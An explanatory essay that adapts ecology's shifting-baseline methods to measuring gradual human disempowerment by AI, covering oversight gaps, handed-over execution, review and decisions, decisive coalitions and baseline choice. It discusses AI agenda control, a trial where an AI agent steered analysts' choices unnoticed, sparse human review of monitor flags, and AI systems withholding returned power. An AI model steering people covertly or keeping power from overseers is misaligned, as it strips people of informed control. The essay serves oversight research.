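# Detecting gradual loss of human control to AI with methods from ecology

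## How acceptable steps can add up to an unnoticed loss of control

Gradual loss of human control to AI is a process in which people hand work to AI systems piece by piece, until they can no longer understand or correct the result. A company might let an AI system draft its replies to customers, then let it send routine replies that no employee reads, and a year later let it decide which replies count as routine. Each change is a delegation, meaning that an AI system takes over a task, a review or a decision from a person. Each delegation may save money and cause no visible harm, but it can also slightly reduce oversight, which means understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for example by finding and correcting errors.

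The loss is hard to notice because the people who judge the newest step usually compare it with the arrangement just before it. Ecologists have studied the same problem for three decades. A fish stock can decline for a century while each group of observers sees only part of the decline, so ecologists use old records, interviews and undisturbed comparison sites to reconstruct all of it. Their methods could also help measure human oversight of AI, which is rarely measured. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organization RAND, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They see this erosion as dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic.

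### Shifting baseline syndrome

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Pauly recalls in *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, an interview by the ocean conservation group Oceana, that the editor needed to fill a page another writer had failed to deliver.

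Pauly argued in the essay that fisheries scientists measure changes against a baseline, which is the size of the stocks and the mix of species at the start of their own careers. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the new scientists adopt the smaller stocks as their baseline. Suppose that a stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 40% during each of three successive careers. The first scientist sees it fall to 60,000 tonnes, the second to 36,000, and the third to about 22,000. Each reports a loss of 40%, but the stock has shrunk by 78% in total. Pauly worried that scientists who start from the wrong baseline underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

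He wanted his colleagues to take old accounts seriously, as astronomers do with centuries-old sightings of comets and sunspots. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy them. A scientist who began work there after the tuna had gone would have had little reason to think of them as missing.

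Shifting baseline syndrome is a gradual change in what people accept as normal, because they compare the present with what they themselves first knew. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies and found it in many countries and kinds of environment. They warn that it can lead people to accept further damage, expect less of nature and support conservation less. The mechanism is not specific to fish. Pauly later wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation begins by assessing "the state of the world and society around it" and judges later changes against that assessment.

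Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguished two forms of the syndrome in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*. In generational amnesia, older people do not pass on what they know, so younger people are unaware of past conditions. In personal amnesia, people forget their own experience. They update their sense of what is normal as conditions change and come to believe things were always much as they are now.

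An office that uses AI could suffer from both generational and personal amnesia. For example, reviewers in a benefits office might read every decision in 2022 but only one in ten by 2026. An employee who joins in 2026 has generational amnesia if they learn that one in ten is the standard and nobody tells them it was ever different. A colleague who did the full reviews in 2022 has personal amnesia if they now remember them as spot checks. A long-serving colleague can correct the newcomer's picture only if they remember the earlier reviews accurately. Otherwise, someone has to find a record from the time.

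Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions to avoid identifying the syndrome where it is absent. The environment must have changed, and the changes that people perceive must agree with the biological data. Similarly, in the benefits office, a long-serving employee's account of how carefully everyone once read the files is weak evidence of a decline unless other evidence shows that they did.

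### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

Pauly's essay explains how people can misjudge a loss, but not why they would keep giving control to AI or why the result might be permanent. Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed an answer to both questions in a January 2025 essay, which they also presented that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their thesis, gradual disempowerment, is that incremental AI adoption can end human influence over society without any sudden takeover.

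Their argument starts with why economies, states and cultures have served people at all. People have had explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy. They have also had implicit influence because institutions have needed them to function. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labor has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. If AI systems do the work and the government depends mainly on taxes from AI profits, that reason weakens, and so does the incentive to give citizens a say. On this account, human participation has kept institutions responsive, and people lose that protection when machines become more competitive in nearly every role.

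Kulveit and colleagues then ask why people would not see this coming and stop it. One reason they give is that decision-makers who keep humans in place at a higher cost will be outcompeted by those who do not. The other is that the pressures spread from one area of society to the next. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. AI could also give states unusual influence over culture and behavior, making it harder for citizens to organize.

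All this describes a possible future, not a measured result. The conference version is labelled "position", meaning that it presents an argument, and it states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The thesis has since reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement over how serious the problem is and uncertainty about what anyone could do.

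Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises an objection that bears directly on detection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, so they depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Societies usually contain conflict. People interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and sometimes reject it, so Jedlička expects futures that branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

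This is a persuasive case against inevitability. But people can oppose a loss only if they notice it, and shifting baseline syndrome may lead them to notice it late or underrate it. Jedlička's account is compatible with this, because he expects much of the conflict to arise from the anticipation of advanced AI. Millions of people could be alarmed about AI in general while the staff of a particular benefits office regard their own cursory reviews as normal. Measurement would help with only part of the problem, since competition may prevent people from reversing a loss even when they see it clearly.

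The scale is also different, because Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, while records, staff and error counts belong to particular organizations. A bank could lose oversight of its lending without any wider disempowerment. But if wider disempowerment did occur, much of it would happen inside organizations like that bank, which is where anyone could measure it.

### What counts as a generation in an organization

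A fisheries scientist's career lasts decades. In an organization, the people and things that carry the sense of what is normal change much faster.

Staff turnover is the closest equivalent. In the United States, the median employee had been with the same employer for 4.1 years in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure Summary* (2026), and 20.6% of employees had been there for a year or less. The median was 4.9 years in the information industry and 7.0 years in the federal government. Half of a typical workforce therefore has no first-hand memory of how the employer worked five years ago. These figures understate the relevant turnover because they measure time with an employer, not time in a post. An employee who moves from sales to claims review after ten years is new to claims review but still counts as having ten years' tenure.

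A change of manager can also change the baseline. In the same survey, people in management occupations had a median of 6.1 years with their employer, longer than most, but a newly appointed manager tends to judge a team by the figures from the first few months in charge. If the team had already stopped checking half of its AI system's work, the manager measures any further change from that level.

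New model releases can reset the baseline within months. When an AI system replaces an older one, people tend to compare it with the old system and no longer with the people who once did the work. Inside AI companies, the word "generation" can be nearly literal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI agents that build their own successors while human oversight weakens. Rewritten procedures can also reset the baseline. Once the manual tells reviewers to sample one file in ten, new employees learn from that version, and the earlier one, which required reading every file, is archived or lost.

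Because these generations are short, a baseline can shift several times in a decade. But the period before delegation is also recent. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI into ordinary offices, in November 2022. If tenure has stayed at its January level, about half of American employees at the end of 2026 had already joined their present employer when ChatGPT was released. These employees may remember how their workplace ran before delegation, whereas marine ecologists have no witnesses to the sea before industrial fishing.

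### Twenty-five steps that all pass

Some organizations plan to delegate in stages. In an interview for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant from the energy industry wanted humans "in the loop" at the start, and expected that growing confidence in the system would let the organization "incrementally release the human". This is a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar tool, but the problem is how the organization decides whether it is safe to reduce human involvement further.

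Suppose an insurer's reviewers have a detection rate of 90%, meaning that they catch 90% of the errors in its claims decisions. The insurer allows any delegation that lowers this rate by no more than 5% of its current value. Over the following years it makes twenty-five delegations, all of which meet the rule because each lowers the rate by only 3% of its current value. The detection rate falls to 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%, after the first delegation and to 0.90 × 0.97²⁵, or about 42%, after the twenty-fifth.

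| Delegations so far | Detection rate | Fall at the latest step | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | – | 100 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 2.7 points | 127 |
| 5 | 77.3% | 2.4 points | 227 |
| 10 | 66.4% | 2.1 points | 336 |
| 15 | 57.0% | 1.8 points | 430 |
| 20 | 48.9% | 1.5 points | 511 |
| 25 | 42.0% | 1.3 points | 580 |

The reviewers missed one error in ten at first and now miss more than half. Each step reduced the share of errors they caught by 3% of its current value, so each drop looked smaller than the one before.

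A stricter rule would slow the decline but not stop it. If every delegation lowers the detection rate by 5%, the rate halves after 14 delegations; at 3% it takes 23, and at 1% it takes 69. The insurer compares each new rate only with the previous one, so the ratio is 0.97 at the first delegation and still 0.97 at the twenty-fifth, and it doesn't show how much has been lost in total. If the insurer had compared each new rate with the original 90%, the second delegation would have exceeded the same 5% allowance, since 0.97² is 0.941, a loss of 5.9%.

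Chance makes a single step even harder to judge. If the insurer tested its reviewers before and after the first delegation, using 200 known errors each time, it should expect them to catch about 180 and then about 175. Luck alone would typically change the difference between the two results by about six errors, so the real decline could easily go unnoticed. After twenty-five delegations, the reviewers would catch about 84, a drop too large to be explained by luck.

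Staff turnover then hides the full decline from employees. At one delegation every two months, the twenty-five delegations take a little over four years, close to the median time that American employees have been with their current employer. Someone who joined after two years would have started when the rate was 62%, while someone who joined a year before the end would have started at 50% and seen only eight points of the 48-point decline.

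The 3% is an assumption to keep the arithmetic clear, but there are known reasons why a delegation can lower detection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists people's habit of leaving mental work to the machine, automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too readily), reduced practice and missing feedback. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system. This lawyer no longer drafts contracts, which is how lawyers learn to notice a clause that someone has left out on purpose. Real losses would vary from one delegation to the next, and some delegations may raise the detection rate, for instance when an AI system points reviewers to errors they would have overlooked.

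A low detection rate can be harmless if the AI system makes far fewer errors than people did. If people made 1,000 errors and reviewers caught 90% of them, 100 would get through. At a detection rate of 42%, the system could make only about 172 errors, 83% fewer, for the same number to get through. The insurer would also depend on the system staying that accurate. If an update introduced a new kind of error, the reviewers would be much less able to find it than they were four years earlier.

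To see the total loss of control, an organization has to measure from a fixed baseline. It must first define human control precisely enough to put numbers on it, then choose a past, present or hypothetical state as the baseline. It can reconstruct a past state from records and by asking long-serving staff what oversight used to be like, while units that still work without AI offer a present comparison. It can then track oversight through routine indicators, such as how often reviewers reject the AI system's output, and check them against direct tests in which it plants errors or makes staff run the process without AI. With those measurements, it can set limits on cumulative change. AI companies, which delegate parts of their own research to AI, are a demanding place to try these methods. In any organization, it also matters which losses the methods would miss.

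## Defining human control so that it can be measured

The insurer in the example above measured human control only by the share of errors its reviewers caught. This measure is useful but incomplete, because it could stay at 90% while the AI system took over decisions that the reviewers never see. An organization therefore has to define control before measuring it.

### Why the amount of delegation is a poor measure

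The easiest thing to count is how much work AI systems do, such as the share of a company's code they write or letters they draft. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such figures do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many people would call the change an improvement. A reader's comment under the post gives the similar example of a piano, which does work the voice would otherwise have to do but lets composers control more of the music than they could by singing.

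Measures of how much work is delegated to AI can also reach their maximum while human control continues to decline. The AI company Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it was adding to its codebase. The figure could then rise by less than ten percentage points, however much more control the company gave up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes measures of this kind as already saturated or soon to be.

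Delegating work to AI can plausibly increase human control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), a study of how AI companies automate their own research and development, points out that researchers who no longer write routine code can spend the time on oversight. AI systems also leave fuller records than people do, including logs of their actions and often their written reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. The paper compares this delegation to the use of modern programming languages. Programmers gave up writing individual processor instructions, which lets them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

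Management theory supports the same view. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, recall Peter Drucker's account of delegation, in which a manager sets goals and limits beforehand, stays out of the work and assesses the results afterwards. A manager who answers every complaint personally might get through ten a day. If they instead write the rules for a team that answers two hundred, and they read twenty of the answers, they influence every decision without making any of them personally.

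Delegation can also improve the work. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), ran a trial at Anthropic in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyzed data with an AI coding agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reported that 55% of analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the loss of human agency at RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his own agency has grown in many ways and that he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

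These gains are real, but delegation alone does not guarantee better control. Freed time improves oversight only if people spend it on oversight. Chan and colleagues note that AI developers might instead spend it making their systems more capable, which could create a need for more oversight. Logs help only if a person or a reliable tool examines them. Baum and colleagues also argue that the comparison with management is limited. A manager can ask a human subordinate "do you see why this matters", correct a misunderstanding and rely on what the subordinate has learned from training and colleagues. An AI agent has no such professional background, and a conversation with it does not guarantee that it will act differently afterwards. Its manager has to spell out in advance much that a human colleague would already know.

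Whether delegation reduces human control therefore depends on what else changes. Two insurers might both let an AI system draft 90% of their decisions. If one moves its former drafters to checking and the other dismisses them, the insurers' control changes in opposite directions even though they delegate the same share of drafting. That share is still worth tracking because it shows when and where the work changed, but it doesn't measure whether anyone still understands the work or can correct it.

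Someone could also agree that people have lost control and welcome it, if the AI system made better decisions than they did. Measurement cannot settle that dispute about values, but both sides would need to know how much control people had lost.

### The gap between oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding and informed control. Oversight capacity is the ability to exercise oversight, which takes expertise, labor and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight happens, and oversight demand is how much the process needs. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved, rather than demand minus capacity, because an organization can have skilled reviewers and fail to use them, whether to save money or through carelessness.

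The oversight needed, the time available for it and the time spent on it can move in different directions. For example, staff at a benefits office make 600 decisions a week, and each needs ten minutes of checking, or 100 hours in total. Senior staff have 120 hours available for checking and use 100, so there is no gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done. The office then has an AI system draft the decisions, and output rises to 2,400 a week. The drafts contain fewer errors, so each needs only five minutes of checking, but the total need rises to 200 hours. Because staff no longer write drafts, the time available for checking rises to 160 hours. The director assigns half of that to a backlog of appeals, so staff spend only 80 hours on checking.

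The gap has grown from zero to 120 hours, even though capacity has grown by a third and each decision needs half as much checking. If the director gave back the other 80 hours, the gap would still be 40 hours. An office that tracked only its capacity, or only the quality of its drafts, would report an improvement.

Hours are a crude measure of oversight because an hour of checking by someone who knows the benefit rules is worth more than an hour by someone who does not. The need for oversight is even harder to measure because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by asking whether the need has risen or fallen, without estimating its absolute level.

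Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can narrow the gap by freeing time, leaving better logs, providing tools that check work more efficiently or thoroughly than people can, or making fewer errors than people do. It can widen the gap if results become too complex for people to follow, if a company cuts the staff who could have checked them, or if the remaining staff lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. The gap can also widen if AI systems make more errors than people, produce more output than anyone can review, or speed up progress so much that each decision carries higher stakes. Several of these effects oppose each other, so only data from the particular organization can show which dominate.

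Chan and colleagues propose ways to collect that data. To test capacity, a company can instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a closed test environment and record how often the company's checks catch the attempt. Time-tracking software can show how many hours people spend reviewing AI output. Lists of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval indicate how much oversight the company needs. To measure the gap itself, the company can randomly sample AI outputs, note how each one was reviewed, and count the defects found later. More defects suggest a wider gap. If the reviews have stayed equally thorough, more defects also suggest that the work now needs more oversight.

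That last measure depends on somebody eventually finding the defects, and methods for catching human errors may miss an AI system's. Staff numbers can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep or even add researchers while AI takes over most of their work.

Control also requires that errors be corrected once people find them. Another reader who commented on the LessWrong post points out that institutions can fail to act on faults their overseers have correctly identified, because they respond slowly or fear liability. A reviewer in the benefits office who reports a faulty rule and waits a year for the correction has understood the process without controlling it. Recording how long the office takes to correct known faults would reveal this lack of control, which a count of review hours would miss.

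### Handing over execution, review and decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides what people delegate into the execution of work, the review of that work, and decision-making. Decision-making consists of choosing what to work on and authorizing steps that would be costly or hard to reverse. The benefits office hands over execution when an AI system drafts its decisions, review when another AI system checks the drafts, and decision-making when an AI system determines which kinds of claim no longer need a caseworker.

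Separating execution, review and decision-making is useful because automation can advance at very different speeds in each, which a single percentage would hide. At AI companies, execution is the most automated, as the figure of 90% for Anthropic's code suggests. Review is also becoming automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Apollo estimates that those 50 are at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Decision-making has changed least, since people still set the broad direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model.

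An average across an organization can hide a complete handover to AI in one part of it. Suppose the benefits office handles ten kinds of claim and has given an AI system all three functions for one of them, housing supplements, while people still do everything for the other nine. The office could truthfully report that it had automated a tenth of its work, even though no person had any part in deciding who gets a housing supplement. Apollo warns of the same problem in AI research and recommends that companies report separately any line of research in which AI leads every task.

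Chan and colleagues and Apollo would sometimes judge the same change differently. Suppose an AI checker catches 95% of errors where human reviewers caught 80%. For Chan and colleagues, this may narrow the oversight gap, because they count monitoring tools as part of oversight capacity. In Apollo's terms, the organization has handed over review. Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters because an AI checker can share blind spots with the system it checks. It might catch 95% of familiar errors but far fewer of a kind that neither system recognizes. An organization that records both the detection rate and who or what detected the errors can see the improvement and how much it now relies on the checker.

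### Which groups can decide

A third definition concerns power. Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to ask which sets of participants can settle a matter. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

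For example, a panel of five people might award research grants by majority vote. Any three members can decide, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
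| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority vote, and AI systems replace its human members one at a time. After two replacements, the three remaining people can still decide any question if they all agree. After the third, the two remaining people need the support of at least one AI system to decide anything, and the three AI systems can decide any question without them if they all agree. The number of human members falls by one with each replacement, so counting them would not show that the third replacement changed who holds the majority.

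The people's position is weak even before that point. Two AI members that run on the same model and read the same files may well vote alike, and then they need only one of the three people to join them for a majority. If the people voted at random, the AI pair would win 87.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for a single member of a five-person panel whose four colleagues vote at random.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the size of the minimal coalitions, their composition, and the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which of the possible groups are decisive. An organization needs all three because each can stay constant while another changes. On the grant panel, there are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so only their composition shows when AI replaces people.

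They also describe three pathways by which AI can erode human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two members left the grant panel and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could decide. Every coalition would still be all human, but the minimal size would have fallen from three to two. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. AI agenda control leaves the votes alone but changes what people vote on.

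In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A five-member panel that keeps majority voting never reaches this state, even with five AI members, because it always has ten minimal coalitions. It would reach it if it agreed to adopt whatever one particular AI system recommended. But a panel that let its human chair decide everything would also reach it, so identifying a loss of human control also requires knowing who belongs to the coalition.

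Boudreaux gives three reasons why people would find it hard to regain control in an end state where AI systems hold power. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. He and Moon therefore recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high.

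Most organizations do not decide by vote, but the same reasoning works for signatures and vetoes. Suppose a bank grants a loan only if an AI system scores the applicant above a cutoff and a credit officer then signs. The AI system can refuse an applicant alone. The bank could correctly say that a person approves every loan, even if no person is involved in most refusals. To find such cases, the bank would have to list who can approve and who can refuse for each type of decision.

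### What counting votes misses

Agenda control can leave all of these counts unchanged. Suppose a housing authority's five-person panel must choose whether to repair, rebuild or sell an old block of flats. Two members prefer to repair it, then to rebuild, then to sell. Two others prefer to rebuild, then to sell, then to repair. The fifth prefers to sell, then to repair, then to rebuild.

If the panel compares only repairing and rebuilding, repairing wins by three votes to two. Rebuilding beats selling by four to one, and selling beats repairing by three to two. Each option wins one comparison, so an AI system that prepares the panel's papers and puts forward only two options determines which of the three wins. It does this even though it has no vote, all ten minimal coalitions consist of people, and every member votes freely.

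Preferences rarely form such a neat circle, but a system that filters options does not need one, because it can leave out the option that most members would have chosen. Boudreaux calls this pathway "practically invisible", because people do not know about the options they never saw. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives everyday cases, including a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. If the AI system shortlists 10 of 300 applicants, the recruiter can choose freely, but only among about 3% of the applicants.

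An AI system can also steer a decision when people see all the options. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory program to all its farms or end it. To do so, they made four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the AI agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

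The agent also leaned toward one of the two final recommendations, which raised the share of analysts who chose it by 17 percentage points, an effect small enough to be due to chance. Its leans on the four earlier choices mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, those leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Most of the agent's influence seems to have come before the final decision, in choices that no count of votes or signatures would include. Throughout, each analyst was still a decisive coalition of one person in Moon and Boudreaux's terms.

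Asking the analysts whether they made the decisions themselves would not have revealed that a coin flip determined most of their analytical choices. The LessWrong post suggests self-reports as one possible sign of disempowerment, but more than half of these analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so the trial does not show that the analysts chose badly. It also does not establish whether the agent convinced them or they merely went along with it.

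An organization can see some of this influence by recording more than the final approval. The World Economic Forum's article recommends that leaders examine what the AI system ranked, filtered, summarized or presented as the default. The recruiter's company could keep the full list of 300 applicants and have someone who has not seen the ranking assess a random sample of those the system rejected. It could also ask recruiters to write down what they are looking for before they open the shortlist. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will otherwise accept whatever it gives him.

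The definitions call for different records, and an organization may already hold some of them in its staff files, software permissions and minutes.

| Definition | What it tracks | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight gap (Chan and colleagues) | Whether oversight keeps up with the need for it | Review hours, reviewers' number and expertise, AI permissions, defects by type of review |
| Three functions (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*) | Which functions people have handed over | Who or what executes, reviews and decides in each process, and the share of AI work that people read |
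| Decisive coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | Who can settle a matter, and without whom | Membership, voting rules, and rights to sign or veto |
| Agenda control (Moon and Boudreaux) | What shapes the choice before people make it | All original options, AI rankings, filters and defaults, and people's views before they saw them |

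## Choosing the point of comparison

Once an organization has decided what to measure, it needs a baseline to compare each measurement with. The same measurement can represent a small or large loss, depending on the baseline.

Suppose a taxi licensing authority tracks the share of consequential decisions, such as granting or suspending a license, that a person examines independently. An examination counts as independent only if the person reads the file and reaches a view before seeing any AI recommendation. The share was 70% in 2019, 60% in 2022, 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2026. The authority first used AI at the end of 2022, and in 2024 it bought its current system, which logs every review. It estimates that without AI the share would still have fallen to 55% by 2026, because its workload grew while its budget shrank.

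| Reference point | Share examined | Fall to 30% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, well before AI | 70% | 57% |
| 2022, the year AI arrived | 60% | 50% |
| 2024, the first year of automatic logs | 40% | 25% |
| 2026, estimated without AI | 55% | 45% |

The director could truthfully tell the public that independent examination had fallen by a quarter, and a critic could truthfully reply that it had fallen by more than half. The authority can avoid some of this dispute by choosing and justifying its reference point before anyone sees the results.

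### Historical dates and the start of the data

Ecologists have measured how much the starting year can matter. Collins, Böhm and Collen (2020), in *Choice of baseline affects historical population trends in hunted mammals*, studied eight North American species using fur harvests recorded by the Canadian government and the Hudson's Bay Company. They estimated past population sizes with a model first developed for marine species. Between 1970 and 2009 the median population grew by 4%, but between 1850 and 2009 it shrank by 15%. Arctic foxes, bobcats, polar bears and beavers had all increased since 1970 but declined since 1850.

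These are estimates, and a harvest depends on the number of hunters as well as the number of animals. But the choice between the two dates matters in practice, because the Living Planet Index, a widely used measure of vertebrate populations, starts in 1970. Someone who used that year as the baseline would conclude that the beaver population is increasing.

A fixed historical date is the right point of comparison for measuring total change. The date has to come before the pressure under study. For generative AI in offices, any year before 2022 will usually do, but a bank that has scored loan applicants by computer for decades would need a much earlier one. A single year can be unusual, so an average over several years would be safer. Collins and colleagues point out that some populations naturally rise and fall in cycles, so an observer who starts at a peak may mistake the next decline for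 damage caused by people. Similarly, if the licensing authority had suffered a scandal in 2018, its staff might have examined far more files than usual in 2019.

Often, though, people use the earliest data they have as the baseline. Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, examined 1,685 records of when monitoring began in Europe, which has one of the longest histories of monitoring. The median starting year was 1990, and only about 12.5% of the schemes began before 1950. By the time most of them started, pressures such as population growth, changes in land use and pollution had passed half their present level, or had peaked and declined. Similarly, *Building a better baseline to estimate 160 years of avian population change* notes that North America's main survey of breeding birds began in the 1960s, well after major changes to the landscape.

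Organizations that adopt AI are likely to have this problem too, because the software that logs reviews may be installed at the same time as the AI system. The licensing authority's automatic log begins at 40%, so an analyst who used only the log would miss the first 30 percentage points of the 40-point fall.

Monitoring also starts at different times for different subjects. In the European data, the median scheme for fish began in 1979 and the median scheme for molluscs in 2001. Suppose two departments of the licensing authority had identical histories, but one had good records from 2019 and the other only from 2024. The first would report a fall of 57% and the second a fall of 25%, so the department with the longer record would look worse. For a fair comparison, the authority should start both in 2024 and report the longer series separately.

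The earliest date with good data is therefore a sensible choice when comparing departments or when nobody can recover older values from archives. The authority should then report a fall of 25% since 2024 and add that it does not know what happened before that.

### Estimating the present without AI

A comparison with 2019 measures the effect of AI together with the effects of everything else that has changed since. Fisheries scientists have the same problem when a fish stock shrinks while the sea is warming. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Marine Fisheries Service, distinguishes a "virgin" stock from an "unfished" one. A virgin stock is one that people have not yet fished to any real extent. An unfished stock can also be theoretical, meaning the stock that would exist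 today without the effect of fishing.

Scientists call the weight of spawning fish in an unfished stock B0. They calculate static B0 once, from conditions before fishing began. Dynamic B0 is the weight that would have been present in a particular year if nobody had ever fished. Scientists estimate it by taking the births, growth and natural deaths in their model of the stock and calculating the weight with no catch. Suppose a stock weighed 100,000 tonnes before fishing and weighs 30,000 tonnes now, but warmer water would have reduced it to 60,000 tonnes even without fishing. The stock is at 30% of static B0 and 50% of dynamic B0.

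The two methods usually agree fairly well. Berger (2019) compared them for 18 groundfish stocks off the US West Coast and found that most results differed by less than 10%, though some by up to 72%, according to *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026), a digest by the New England Fishery Management Council.

The licensing authority can estimate its own equivalent of dynamic B0 from workload and staffing. In 2019 it made 10,000 consequential decisions, and its staff had time to examine 7,000 of them, or 70%. In 2026 it made 12,000. Its budget plans from before it adopted AI would have paid for enough staff to examine 6,600, or 55%. Staff actually examined 3,600, or 30%. Of the 40-point fall since 2019, workload and budget account for 15 points and AI accounts for the other 25.

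This is the right comparison for deciding whether to change how the authority uses AI. The other 15 points still matter, since a driver whose file nobody examined is just as badly off when the cause is a budget cut. The result also depends on an estimate of what the figure would be without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If that figure were 45%, the fall would be 33%, and if it were 65%, the fall would be 54%. Data from a similar authority that still works without AI could help check the estimate.

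A more serious error arises when AI has affected the numbers that go into the estimate. Methot and colleagues caution that dynamic B0 assumes that fishing has not changed the biology of the stock. Fishing can change it, for example by favoring fish that mature early. *Can fisheries-induced evolution shift reference points for fisheries management?* warns that reference points gradually lose their intended meaning unless scientists account for such changes.

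In the licensing authority, the corresponding change would be a loss of staff or skill. Suppose the authority cut reviewers' posts because it had bought an AI system, and the remaining staff could examine at most 4,800 files. An analyst who used this figure as the capacity without AI would calculate a share of 40%. The estimated fall due to AI would then shrink from 45% to 25%, because the analyst would have treated part of the damage as background. The estimate should therefore use figures that AI could not have influenced, such as the earlier budget plans.

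Turcotte and colleagues (2026), whose work NEFMC also summarizes, found this kind of drift in cod from the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence. The stock collapsed in the 1990s, and dynamic estimates of its unfished size collapsed too. The researchers warn that reference points based on recent productivity can make such a stock look healthier than it is, which they call a form of shifting baseline syndrome. Berger advises managers to use static measures for historical context together with dynamic measures for current capacity and the effect of fishing.

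### How much oversight the work requires

None of these comparisons shows how much oversight is enough. To determine that, an organization needs a functional standard, the level at which the system still does its job. American fisheries rules use minimum stock size as such a standard. Below that size, a stock is at risk of losing its capacity to keep producing its maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest average catch it can support over the long term.

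A functional standard can also describe a process. Turner (2025), in *The “Shifting Baseline Syndrome” Concept Can Apply to Ecosystem Process Rates*, gives the example of kelp in the Pacific Northwest. Hunters had wiped out the local sea otters by about 1910. Sea urchins, which the otters used to eat, then multiplied and consumed the kelp. On this account, the process to protect is predation, at a level high enough to control the urchins.

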